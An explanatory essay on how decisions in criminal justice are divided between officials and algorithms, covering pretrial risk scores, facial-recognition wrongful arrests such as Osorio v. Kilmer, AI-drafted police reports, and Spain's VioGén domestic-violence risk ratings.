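# Human and machine decision-making in criminal justice: which decisions people should keep

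## Predictions, decisions and the ways to divide them

In a criminal case, police officers, lawyers, judges and juries decide whether to stop a person, arrest them, charge them, hold them before trial, convict them, punish them and let them out early. Statistical models began to help with some of these decisions in the 1920s (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*). Today software also compares faces with photographs in a database, rates how likely a defendant is to miss court, and drafts judgments.

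Many risk assessment tools are simpler than the label "artificial intelligence" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods. A typical tool gives fixed weights to a handful of facts, such as age and past convictions, and adds them up.

Which decisions a person should keep depends partly on accuracy. It also depends on who ought to hold power over someone's liberty, so it may be wrong to let a machine decide even if it predicts better than a judge.

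### Who decides now

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System*, an official guide to the American process, describes most of the sequence below. The details vary between states and vary more between countries.

| Decision | Who holds it in the United States | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Police officer | Whether there is reasonable suspicion |
| Arrest | Police officer, sometimes with a judge's warrant | Whether there is probable cause to believe the person committed an offence |
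| Charge | Prosecutor; in some cases also a grand jury of citizens | Whether the evidence supports formal charges |
| Bail | Judge or magistrate | Whether the person will return to court and, in many places, whether they are dangerous |
| Verdict | Jury, or a judge sitting alone | Whether the prosecution has proved guilt |
| Sentence | Judge; in some places a jury, above all in capital cases | What punishment to impose within the legal limits |
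| Parole | Parole board | Whether to release a prisoner before the full sentence ends |

The table makes trials look more common than they are. Plea bargains produce 90 to 95% of convictions, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, so in most cases the prosecutor's choice of charge and offer determines much of what the table assigns to juries and judges.

All these officials have discretion, meaning legal authority to act on their own judgment within limits. The Bureau of Justice Statistics explains that legislatures grant it because they cannot foresee the circumstances of every crime. That is also a reason to doubt that any fixed formula could cover all those circumstances.

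Tools have spread furthest in decisions that depend on a forecast. *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used a pretrial assessment tool. Judges mostly treat the output as advice, according to *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND study for the Council on Criminal Justice. The study recommends that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, sentences or charges. That recommendation does not mention bail, although a bail decision can put someone in jail before they are convicted.

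### From a score to a recommendation

A prediction is a statement about what is likely. A decision commits someone to act, and whoever makes it has to weigh consequences, rights and what the person affected deserves, as well as what is likely. A risk score is only a prediction. It is a number or category for how likely a person is to do something, such as miss court.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how predictions from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, become recommendations. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning the scores into a recommendation such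 as "release" or "require cash bail". Two counties can therefore give opposite recommendations for the same defendant even when they agree about the risk.

Somebody has to write that framework, including the cut-off score above which the court is to treat a person as high risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that sometimes the tool's builders choose the cut-off alone, sometimes a government agency does, and sometimes they choose it together.

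Even a perfect risk score would predict only what would happen if the court did not intervene, and a judge also needs to know what difference intervening would make. Imai and colleagues instead sort defendants into four groups by what would happen under each choice. Some would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, some would avoid one only with bail, some would be arrested either way, and some would be arrested only if bail were imposed. A high risk score does not distinguish people whom bail would keep from a new arrest from those who would be arrested anyway.

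How much a prediction leaves out depends on the decision. The law on bail confines judges to a narrow set of concerns, chiefly return to court and public safety, so a score can cover much of what they must consider. At sentencing, judges also weigh remorse, culpability and society's sense of just deserts. Ludwig and Mullainathan call it omitted payoff bias when an algorithm looks better than a judge because the comparison counts only the outcome the algorithm predicts. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, a 2024 law review essay, Solove and Matsumi argue that an algorithm can try to predict reoffending but cannot settle how much reoffending should count in a sentence. They add that the question of guilt can have a correct answer, while the right length of a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment. I don't think this makes verdicts easy to automate, because court records contain verdicts,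 which can be wrong.

### Five ways to divide authority

Bail is a convenient case for seeing how a person and a machine can share a decision.

- **Person alone.** The judge reads the file and decides without a tool.
- **Machine as adviser.** The judge sees a score or recommendation, and nothing happens until the judge acts.
- **Machine default with override.** The recommendation takes effect unless a person overrides it, that is, makes a decision that departs from it.
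- **One-way override.** The person may depart in one direction only. A judge could release someone the tool would hold, for instance, but could not hold someone the tool would release.
- **Machine alone.** The output is the decision.

An algorithm meant only to advise can gradually become the default in practice, even if the formal rule has not changed. Solove and Matsumi expect officials who depart from an algorithm to face suspicion and demands for extensive justification. A judge who has to justify every disagreement with the algorithm, but never has to justify agreeing, has a reason to agree.

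One-way rules are less familiar, but a joint statement by American defence lawyers' organisations comes close to one. As Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research summarises it, courts should use assessment results to set conditions of release, not to justify detention. Warren and colleagues cite a more general scale of autonomy, from level 0, where the user directs everything, to level 4, where the system acts without human intervention. That scale does not distinguish overrides towards detention from overrides towards release. The difference matters a great deal in criminal justice, because a needless detention harms the defendant, while a mistaken release may harm a stranger.

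Whether overrides improve decisions depends on what the judge and the algorithm each base their predictions on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this with a simple model in which X stands for the recorded facts (age, charges and criminal record). The algorithm's prediction, f(X), depends only on those facts. The judge's prediction, g(X, U, ε), also depends on private information, U, and noise, ε. Private information means facts that the judge sees and the algorithm does not, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise includes fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other factors with little or no bearing on risk. The functions f and g can also differ because a judge may give the same recorded fact more or less weight than the algorithm does.

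Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two extremes for a judge who has information the algorithm lacks. In one, every override improves on the algorithm's decision. In the other, the judge always draws the wrong inference from the additional information, and the algorithm is right whenever they disagree. They call the task of telling when to follow the algorithm the "override problem" and regard it as unsolved.

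### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, police would rearrest 200 before trial if the court released them all. This share is realistic, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a rate of 20 to 30% for rearrests of any kind. A risk score flags 300 of the defendants as high risk, including 110 of the 200 whom police would rearrest.

| | Rearrest if released | No rearrest if released | Total |
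|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 610 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 190 people whom the score flags but who are not arrested again are false positives. The 90 whom it does not flag but who are arrested again are false negatives. The score classifies 110 + 610 = 720 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 72%. A rule that flags nobody classifies 800 correctly, or 80%.

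A rule that predicts no defendant will be rearrested is more accurate than the score, because most defendants would not be rearrested and accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. A court therefore learns very little from accuracy about whether to use the score.

To decide whether to detain people with a flag, the court has to judge how bad each error is, which no algorithm can settle. If detention prevents rearrest, detaining everyone with a flag avoids 110 rearrests and causes 190 needless detentions. This is justified only if a missed rearrest counts at least 190/110, or about 1.73, times as much as a needless detention.

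The calculation also favors the score, because it counts no harm from detaining the other 110. If the court counts the harm of detention for all 300, a rearrest has to be about 2.73 times as bad as a detention.

Lowering the cut-off reduces missed rearrests but increases needless detentions. If a lower cut-off flags 500 people and catches 150 of the 200 who would be rearrested, missed rearrests fall from 90 to 50 and needless detentions rise from 190 to 350. The court avoids 40 more rearrests but makes 160 more needless detentions, four for each rearrest avoided. Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whom to detain. Someone who thinks a missed rearrest is three times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the higher cut-off, while someone who thinks it is five times as bad should prefer the lower one.

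In a cost-benefit analysis that Pollanen cites, Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only when the risk is substantially above 50%. In the example, 37% of the flagged group would be rearrested, so detaining the whole group would not meet that threshold.

Flags are wrong much more often when the outcome is rare. In most American jurisdictions, 2 to 5% of defendants are rearrested for violence before trial. Suppose the rate is 3%, and the score still flags 55% of the people who would be rearrested and 24% of everyone else. Of 1,000 defendants, it now flags about 16 of the 30 who would be rearrested for violence and about 230 who would not, so roughly one flag in 15 is correct. Pollanen uses the likelihood ratio, which here is 55% divided by 24%, or about 2.3. At a 3% rate, the ratio would have to reach 32 for a flag to be right half the time, and he puts current tools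 at about 2 to 6.

### How well the scores rank people

Since each cut-off produces its own errors, researchers usually report a measure that does not depend on a cut-off, the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who would be rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who would not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Using the two cut-offs in the example to divide defendants into high, medium and low risk gives a score with an AUC of about 0.69.

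That is typical of real tools. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools from the literature up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the values ran from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of sentencing tools, found 0.57 to 0.75 in its larger studies. Desmarais and colleagues describe the pretrial results as typically "good to excellent". That may be fair by the conventions of the field, but a tool that scores in the middle of this range can make the errors in the table above.

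The AUC also stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer. Pollanen estimates that at an AUC of 0.70, a high-risk flag is right about 70% of the time if half of all defendants would have the outcome, but about 10% of the time if 3% would. The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to reoffend. Few validation studies report calibration.

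A score can also rank people well by tracking something as simple as age. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested whether scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in sentencing and supervision, measure anything beyond youth. The scores had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for age, so they sorted defendants by age almost as well as by rearrest, the outcome they are meant to predict. The test failed to show that the scores measure anything beyond age, but it did not rule that out.

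### The outcomes nobody sees

That study could use only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend. Nearly all research on these tools has the same gap, known as selective labels, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released.

The worked example avoided this problem by assuming that we know what all 1,000 people would do if released. If the court had detained the 300 people with flags, its records would show 700 releases and 90 rearrests. The court could identify those 90 false negatives, but it could not tell the 190 people it detained needlessly (the false positives) from the other 110.

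Judges may have detained some defendants because of information that is not in the data, so researchers cannot safely assume that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a better method for courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Researchers start with the cases of a lenient judge, who released many people and so left many outcomes on record. They have the algorithm choose whom else to detain until the detention rate matches that of a strict judge. They then compare crime by the defendants who would still be released with crime by those the strict judge released. This method works for detaining more people, but it cannot show what would happen if courts released defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

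Even recorded outcomes are imperfect, because many crimes go unreported and rearrests depend partly on where police look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving other evidence the weight it deserves. If the bias is strong, a judge advised by a machine will decide much as the machine alone would, regardless of who has the legal authority to decide. Solove and Matsumi consider this danger serious and cite research in which people deferred to automated systems and overlooked the systems' errors.

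In studies of judges so far, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides of risk scores and no evidence of over-reliance. But the good studies cover only a few tools, almost all of them in American courts. I think this is decent evidence about judges using risk scores, but weak evidence about anyone else, such as a detective with a facial recognition match.

Researchers sometimes call reluctance to follow a prediction tool "algorithm aversion", but Ludwig and Mullainathan object that the phrase assumes the algorithm is almost always right. A judge who overrides it may be using information the algorithm lacks or reacting to noise, so frequent overrides do not prove good judgment either. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how defendants would have behaved if released, which they have to estimate for those who were detained.

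## Arrest on a face match: Osorio v. Kilmer in Kentucky

A detective with a facial recognition match has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. That question has a correct answer, which police can often find with a few phone calls. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective in Kentucky had him jailed without making any such calls. His lawsuit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, led to a ruling in November 2026 on whether software alone can provide grounds for an arrest.

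### From a bank camera to a jail

*FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, from the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), gives a detailed chronology of Osorio's allegations. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, apparently with a fake Texas driver's license. The teller refused and the man left. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, took a still from the bank's security camera and ran it through facial recognition software.

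The software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of somebody else. Kilmer chose Osorio, for reasons not explained in the lawsuit. Osorio's side says he and the man at the bank had different haircuts, head shapes and features, and had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

Kilmer then applied for an arrest warrant, writing that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and not mentioning facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and sent him to Kentucky, where he faced an indictment for felony forgery. He was released on bond on January 24, after 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the charges on May 7, after he proved he was at work in Nebraska when the man walked into the bank. In January 2026 he sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest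 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, but that was the year of the bank incident, and the newsletter's more exact dates are consistent with one another.

People formally controlled every step, since a detective chose the suspect, a court issued the warrant and prosecutors took up the case. But if the court and the prosecutors relied on Kilmer's account, they reviewed his conclusion without knowing where it came from.

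### How a face search ranks candidates

Face search software converts the face in the police image, called the probe image, into a list of numbers. It does the same for every photograph in a database, which may hold booking photos, driver's license photos or pictures copied from the web. It then ranks the stored faces by their similarity to the probe and shows an officer the top of the ranking.

A face search always ranks someone first, so if the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks like him. Many systems therefore return nobody who scores below a cut-off. This helps, but in a large database some innocent people will score above almost any useful cut-off.

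Suppose a database holds 10 million people, and each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off for a given probe. A search then typically returns about 10 innocent people. Suppose also that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, and always scores above the cut-off if he is. If the probe is so poor that the candidates are in effect ranked at random, a detective who picks one of them has a 1/2 × 1/11 chance, or one in 22, of picking the culprit. With an excellent probe, the culprit would rank first whenever he was in the database, so the top candidate would be the culprit half the time, which is the most that better ranking could achieve.

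Police in Cleveland, Ohio, got a list of this kind in a murder investigation. According to the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group, officers testified that the search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people". Police focused on one of those people, a man named Tolbert.

### What the judge ruled

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. According to ID Tech, which relays a Reuters report, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

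The rule he applied comes from the Fourth Amendment, which Luckett (2025) quotes in a law review article on facial recognition: "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause". Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) explains probable cause as a common-sense judgment that, on the facts police know, there is a fair probability that the person committed the offence. This standard is lower than the one for proof at trial, but a one-in-22 chance would be hard to call a fair probability.

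More accurate software might make a face match enough for an arrest if the only problem with matches is that they are often wrong. But Brennan-Marquez argues in *Plausible Cause* that probable cause has always required more than probability. On this view, police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. A similarity score alone would not be enough, however accurate the system. A reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, sees merit in this account of probable cause but objects that the argument about machines relies on a hypothetical device that hides flaws in the reasoning.

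Face matches complicate the arguments on both sides, because a judge cannot follow the software's calculation but can compare the two photographs. If Osorio looked as different from the man at the bank as he alleges, putting the pictures side by side in the warrant application might have prevented the arrest.

The evidence police need may also depend on what they want to do with it. Abelson argues in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* (2025) that the Supreme Court implicitly considers how far police intrude on privacy or liberty when it decides whether they had probable cause. If so, evidence that justifies a brief search may not justify an arrest. Many useful follow-ups to a face match, such as asking an employer whether someone was at work, need no warrant.

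Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky explained, in an opinion about a different arrest published by FindLaw, that an officer has this protection unless he violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. The right not to be arrested without probable cause is older than facial recognition. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation, but Meredith disagreed and treated the alleged error as obvious.

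The warrant did not protect Kilmer either. A judge's approval of an arrest normally helps the officer's defence, but it helps much less if the officer left out facts that would have changed the judge's mind. Meredith saw "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so none of this establishes what happened. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he can raise immunity again once both sides have produced evidence. Because Meredith is a trial judge, other courts may find his reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

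### Why a "lead only" policy did not prevent the arrest

According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy against what Kilmer allegedly did, under which a face match is an investigative lead and cannot establish identity on its own. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a similar model policy, under which a face search alone does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant.

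Such a rule works only if someone notices when an officer breaks it. The phrase "investigatory tools" gave the court no reason to ask whether a detective had looked for evidence beyond the match. Cleveland police likewise did not tell the judge who approved the search of Tolbert's home that they were relying on facial recognition. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The ACLU of Ohio reports that the trial judge suppressed that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and that prosecutors appealed. Concealing the use of facial recognition thus put a murder prosecution at risk, even if the software had identified the right man.

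The allegations in a Florida case are worse in one respect, because the officer is accused of leaving out evidence that pointed away from the man arrested. Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers on the opposite coast, was arrested at home in front of his wife on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application did not mention that a police search of license plate records had indicated Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. Nor did it mention that the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which Dillon could hardly have been from Fort Myers. The application also allegedly omitted his denial, the differences between his features and the suspect's, and the low quality of the probe image.

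Osorio alleges that the detective did not check the match, while Dillon alleges that police checked, got a result in his favor and kept it from the judge. A rule requiring officers to corroborate a match would address Osorio's case, but Dillon's would need a rule requiring them to report what their checks found.

A second Jacksonville case involved the county sheriff's officers. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) investigated the arrest of a 38-year-old man she calls "Nick". The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case record expunged, but a police report that should have disappeared remained. Payne links this and other wrongful arrests to a lack of investigative rigor and faulty use of the software.

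A Tennessee woman lost far more time than Osorio did. She spent six months in detention over North Dakota bank thefts she did not commit, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She is suing for $10 million and alleges that police improperly relied on a face match.

The problem is not only American. Britain's police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that it had found investigators treating face matches as evidence.

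### The case for using the tool, and where to set the cut-off

Police have good reason to want face searches, because a detective may have a clear picture of a culprit but no name, as when a stranger with a false license tries to defraud a bank. A search can suggest a few names, and a wrong one does little harm if police rule it out before arresting anyone. The Kentucky League of Cities' model policy claims more generally that the technology helps police investigate crime and increases public safety.

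The number of known errors is also small. By the ACLU's count, which Recording Law cites, Dillon is at least the fifteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many arrests began with a face search. The count is also probably too low, since a defendant who reads only that police used "investigatory tools" may never learn that software picked him out.

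Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) compares police systems with tests for infectious disease. Doctors often accept more false positives to avoid missing contagious patients, and medical professionals then review the individual cases. A low cut-off in a face search is defensible for the same reason, but only if detectives investigate the people it identifies.

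The choice of cut-off can also affect some groups much more than others. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face search that British police run on their national database. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database wrongly returned a candidate. At a low cut-off, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

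Police leaders responded by raising the cut-off, which greatly reduced the disparity, but they reversed the change after forces complained of losing leads, the Guardian reported in December 2025. The higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had grounds to complain. But the lower cut-off that restored those leads also restored the higher risk of false matches, above all for Black women.

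These results come from one British system, and they do not show how accurate the software in Kentucky was for someone like Osorio.

### Checks that do not depend on the face

A human check adds little if an innocent lookalike would also pass it. The software lists people because they resemble the culprit, so a person who checks the resemblance again mostly repeats the software's work.

In the poor-probe example above, the candidate the detective picks has a one-in-22 chance of being the culprit. Suppose the detective shows the candidate's photograph to the bank teller, who would always recognise the real culprit but would also say yes to 80% of innocent lookalikes. If the teller says yes, the chance that the candidate is guilty rises only to about one in 18. Suppose instead that the detective checks records of where the candidate was that day, and that only 1% of innocent candidates were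 anywhere near the bank. If the records put him there, the chance rises to about 83%.

| Check before an arrest | How much it adds to the match |
|---|---|
| The detective compares the two photographs | Little, though it can catch obvious mismatches |
| A witness looks at the candidate's photograph alone | Little, because the witness is also judging resemblance |
| A second examiner compares several candidates without knowing the software's ranking | Some, because the examiner does not know which answer to confirm |
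| Police check work, phone, travel or license plate records | A lot, because a lookalike was probably somewhere else |
| Police compare fingerprints from the scene | A lot, because people who look alike do not share fingerprints |

In a brief in the *Woodruff* case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness's identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive. A traditional photo lineup does not fully solve this. If the software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, and an officer chose the other faces from a rough description, the suspect will tend to stand out even when he is innocent.

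Records can also mislead. A culprit's car can stay at home while he travels, and a friend can lie about where he was. But these errors are largely independent of face-matching errors, so the two kinds of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

Who does the location check also matters, because a detective who has already seen the software's answer is open to automation bias. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) sees this danger in police use of AI generally. Giving the check to a colleague who does not know how the name came up would reduce the risk with little extra effort.

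Police then have to report the result to the judge. In the warrant application, they could state that they used a face search, include the probe image and the matched photograph, say how many candidates the search returned, and list every check they made afterward, including those that pointed away from the suspect. With that information, the judge could have questioned the arrests of Osorio and Dillon. Lawmakers in New Jersey are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

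Disclosure of AI use affected an Arizona drunk-driving case in November 2026. A judge learned that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report, found no probable cause and released the suspect (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The judge did not rule out the case returning to court (ABC News, 2026, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*). An officer's use of AI does not show that a report is wrong, and if judges automatically reject such reports, officers will have a reason to hide that they used it.

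The judge still had good reason to look closely. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. It can affect probable cause findings, pretrial detention and plea bargains. Software can now draft the report from an audio recording. If an officer approves the draft without carefully checking it against what happened, a mistake in it can pass for the officer's own observation.

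### Stops that begin with a prediction

Police can usually stop a car without a judge's approval, so nobody outside the police reviews the grounds beforehand. A post in Techdirt's *probable cause* archive describes a 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass their results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

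A prediction alone would be a weak basis for such a stop, because an officer needs reasonable suspicion and an unusual pattern of payments may have nothing to do with crime. But American law allows an officer who sees a traffic violation to stop the driver even if the real motive is something else. An officer can therefore act on the software's prediction but use a broken tail light as the legal ground for the stop, and a court reviewing it may consider only the tail light.

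Selective labels make these predictions hard to test too, because police never learn what was in the cars they let pass. If one search in 20 turned up contraband, police would also have to stop drivers at random to learn whether the software had done better than chance. That would mean stopping more people without suspicion.

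## Police risk ratings in Spain and Durham

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, police have to decide before she leaves the station how much protection to give her. In most of the country they use VioGén, a system that has rated the risk of another attack since July 2007. From 2016 to 2020, Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether arrested people would offend again. A needlessly high rating in Spain mostly takes up police time, while in Durham it could deprive the arrested person of a chance to avoid prosecution.

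### How VioGén turns answers into protection

VioGén's questionnaire measures 35 factors (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, 2026). These include whether the man used a weapon and whether he is controlling (The New York Times, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, 2024). Some answers count for more than others, including those that report signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies in the man.

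The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from Spain's Interior Ministry. An officer, never the woman herself, fills in the form and is supposed to compare her account with information from witnesses, relatives and documents. The possible answers are yes, no and "not known". The software then assigns one of four ratings, each with measures that police must carry out. It does not learn from new cases or change its cut-offs as it runs.

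| Rating | Active cases, October 2026 | Main police measures | Next routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Phone numbers that reach police at any hour, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | 16,405 | A personal interview, occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools, checks that the man is obeying any court measures | Within 30 days |
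| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | Constant protection in person, intensive control of the man's movements | Within 72 hours |

Each rating includes the measures for the ratings below it and adds more. The step from low to medium affects the most women, because it separates advice and phone calls from patrols. The case counts come from Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026). Elia notes that judges, not the police system, decide on restraining orders and tracking devices. For police protection, VioGén's rating is a default that officers can override.

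### What officers may change

Officers may raise a rating if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, but they may not lower one. Although the protocol's definitions describe this loosely as modifying the result, the clauses on the first assessment and on later reviews both allow only increases.

Police have not always worked that way. In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The algorithm had rated her risk as low. Officers made no further inquiries and recorded it as "no apreciado", a level below low that meant they had detected no particular risk.

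The details fit the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her near Seville in 2016, about a month after she went to the police. The New York Times attributes her "negligible" risk rating to VioGén. If the two accounts concern the same woman, one of the algorithm's best-known failures was partly due to a person who overrode it and lowered the rating. The rating also influenced the judge, who cited it when refusing her a restraining order.

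Officials told The New York Times that police accept VioGén's ratings about 95% of the time. That figure dates from 2024, before the current protocol took effect. It does not prove automation bias, because about 83% of active cases then had ratings at the bottom of the scale. Two people who each put a random 83% of cases there would agree on at least 69% of all cases, and officers who looked at the same facts as the software would agree with it on many more.

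Officers may also be reluctant to raise ratings because a higher rating creates compulsory work for their own unit. In some places one officer looks after more than 100 women, according to a police union.

Spanish officers may not lower the rating the software produces, but they can still influence it through the answers they enter. An officer who thinks a woman is exaggerating can tick "no" or "not known" where a colleague would have ticked "yes". A study of a different questionnaire in England and Wales, *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that victims' answers varied with the officer who asked the questions. The effect was strongest for controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical injuries.

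### Killings after low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. She won a restraining order a few days later, but family and friends say her husband largely ignored it. He killed her seven weeks after she went to the police. Neighbors had heard her screams during the January attack, but those who spoke to The New York Times said police had not interviewed them. Officers can raise a rating, but they need to collect the information that would justify doing so.

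Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and mid-2024, and 247 of them had a VioGén rating. The ministry declined to release the ratings. The New York Times found 98 of the ratings in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of those were negligible or low.

Of the women killed, 56% had ratings at the bottom of the scale, but so did 83% of all the women rated. A woman with a medium rating or higher was therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. This estimate is rough, because the 83% comes from cases open in 2024 while the reports cover 2010 to 2022. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, put only 3% of women at medium or above, which would make the ratio about 25. On either figure, VioGén did better than chance at identifying the women in most danger, but it still rated most of the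 women who were killed below medium.

The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. A larger problem is that the count of 98 deaths leaves out any woman who survived because VioGén gave her a high rating and she received protection as a result.

The table compares the tool with two guesses about how officers would do on their own. It assumes that 100 women would be killed without protection, and that half of those rated medium or above survive as a result.

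| Who assigns the ratings | Endangered women rated medium or above | Women saved | Women killed | Share of those killed who had low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | 60 | 30 | 70 | 40 of 70, or 57% |
| Officers alone, if they are worse | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Officers alone, if they are better | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 of 60, or 33% |

Here VioGén identifies most of the women in danger, yet most of the women who die have low ratings. Spain's real records contain only the first row, and even there they leave out the women saved. Whether Spain should prefer the tool to its officers depends on which of the other two rows is closer to the truth, and the count of deaths can't show that. In a commentary on the state's liability for inadequate ratings, Magro Servet (2021) argues that nobody can be sure a high rating would have prevented the crime.

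The government's best evidence for VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. A fall that large is encouraging, but some or all of it may be due to the patrols that came with the software or to other changes after Spain's 2004 law on violence against women. In *Policía predictiva*, Martinez, Garcia and colleagues also interpret the scarce data as showing fewer repeat attacks, and complain that outside researchers cannot get the information needed to find problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that even VioGén's critics, outside the far right, did not think Spain would be better off without it. They may well be right, but nobody has published a comparison of VioGén with unaided officers.

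### The revised system of 2025

The ministry began running new software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and the protocol that governs it took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The most visible change was the removal of the "no apreciado" (negligible) risk rating. According to the protocol, the label did not match reality, since some women who had it were later attacked, a few of them seriously. About 8% of women with a negligible rating had reported being harmed again, compared with 14% of those with a low rating.

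In practice, the reform changed less than the new label suggests. Under the old rules, as the Ministerio de Igualdad described them, women at the lowest level got the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, plus a review every three months. A woman with a low rating and no court measures now gets a review within 90 days, about the same interval. In October 2026, 83.7% of active cases were at the bottom of the scale, almost exactly the same share as before the reform.

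Officers now have to tell each woman her rating and the main reasons for it. The victims The New York Times interviewed in 2024 rarely knew what part the algorithm had played in their cases. Knowing the reasons could help a woman correct a wrong answer on the form, so the rule is a useful check on both the software and the officer.

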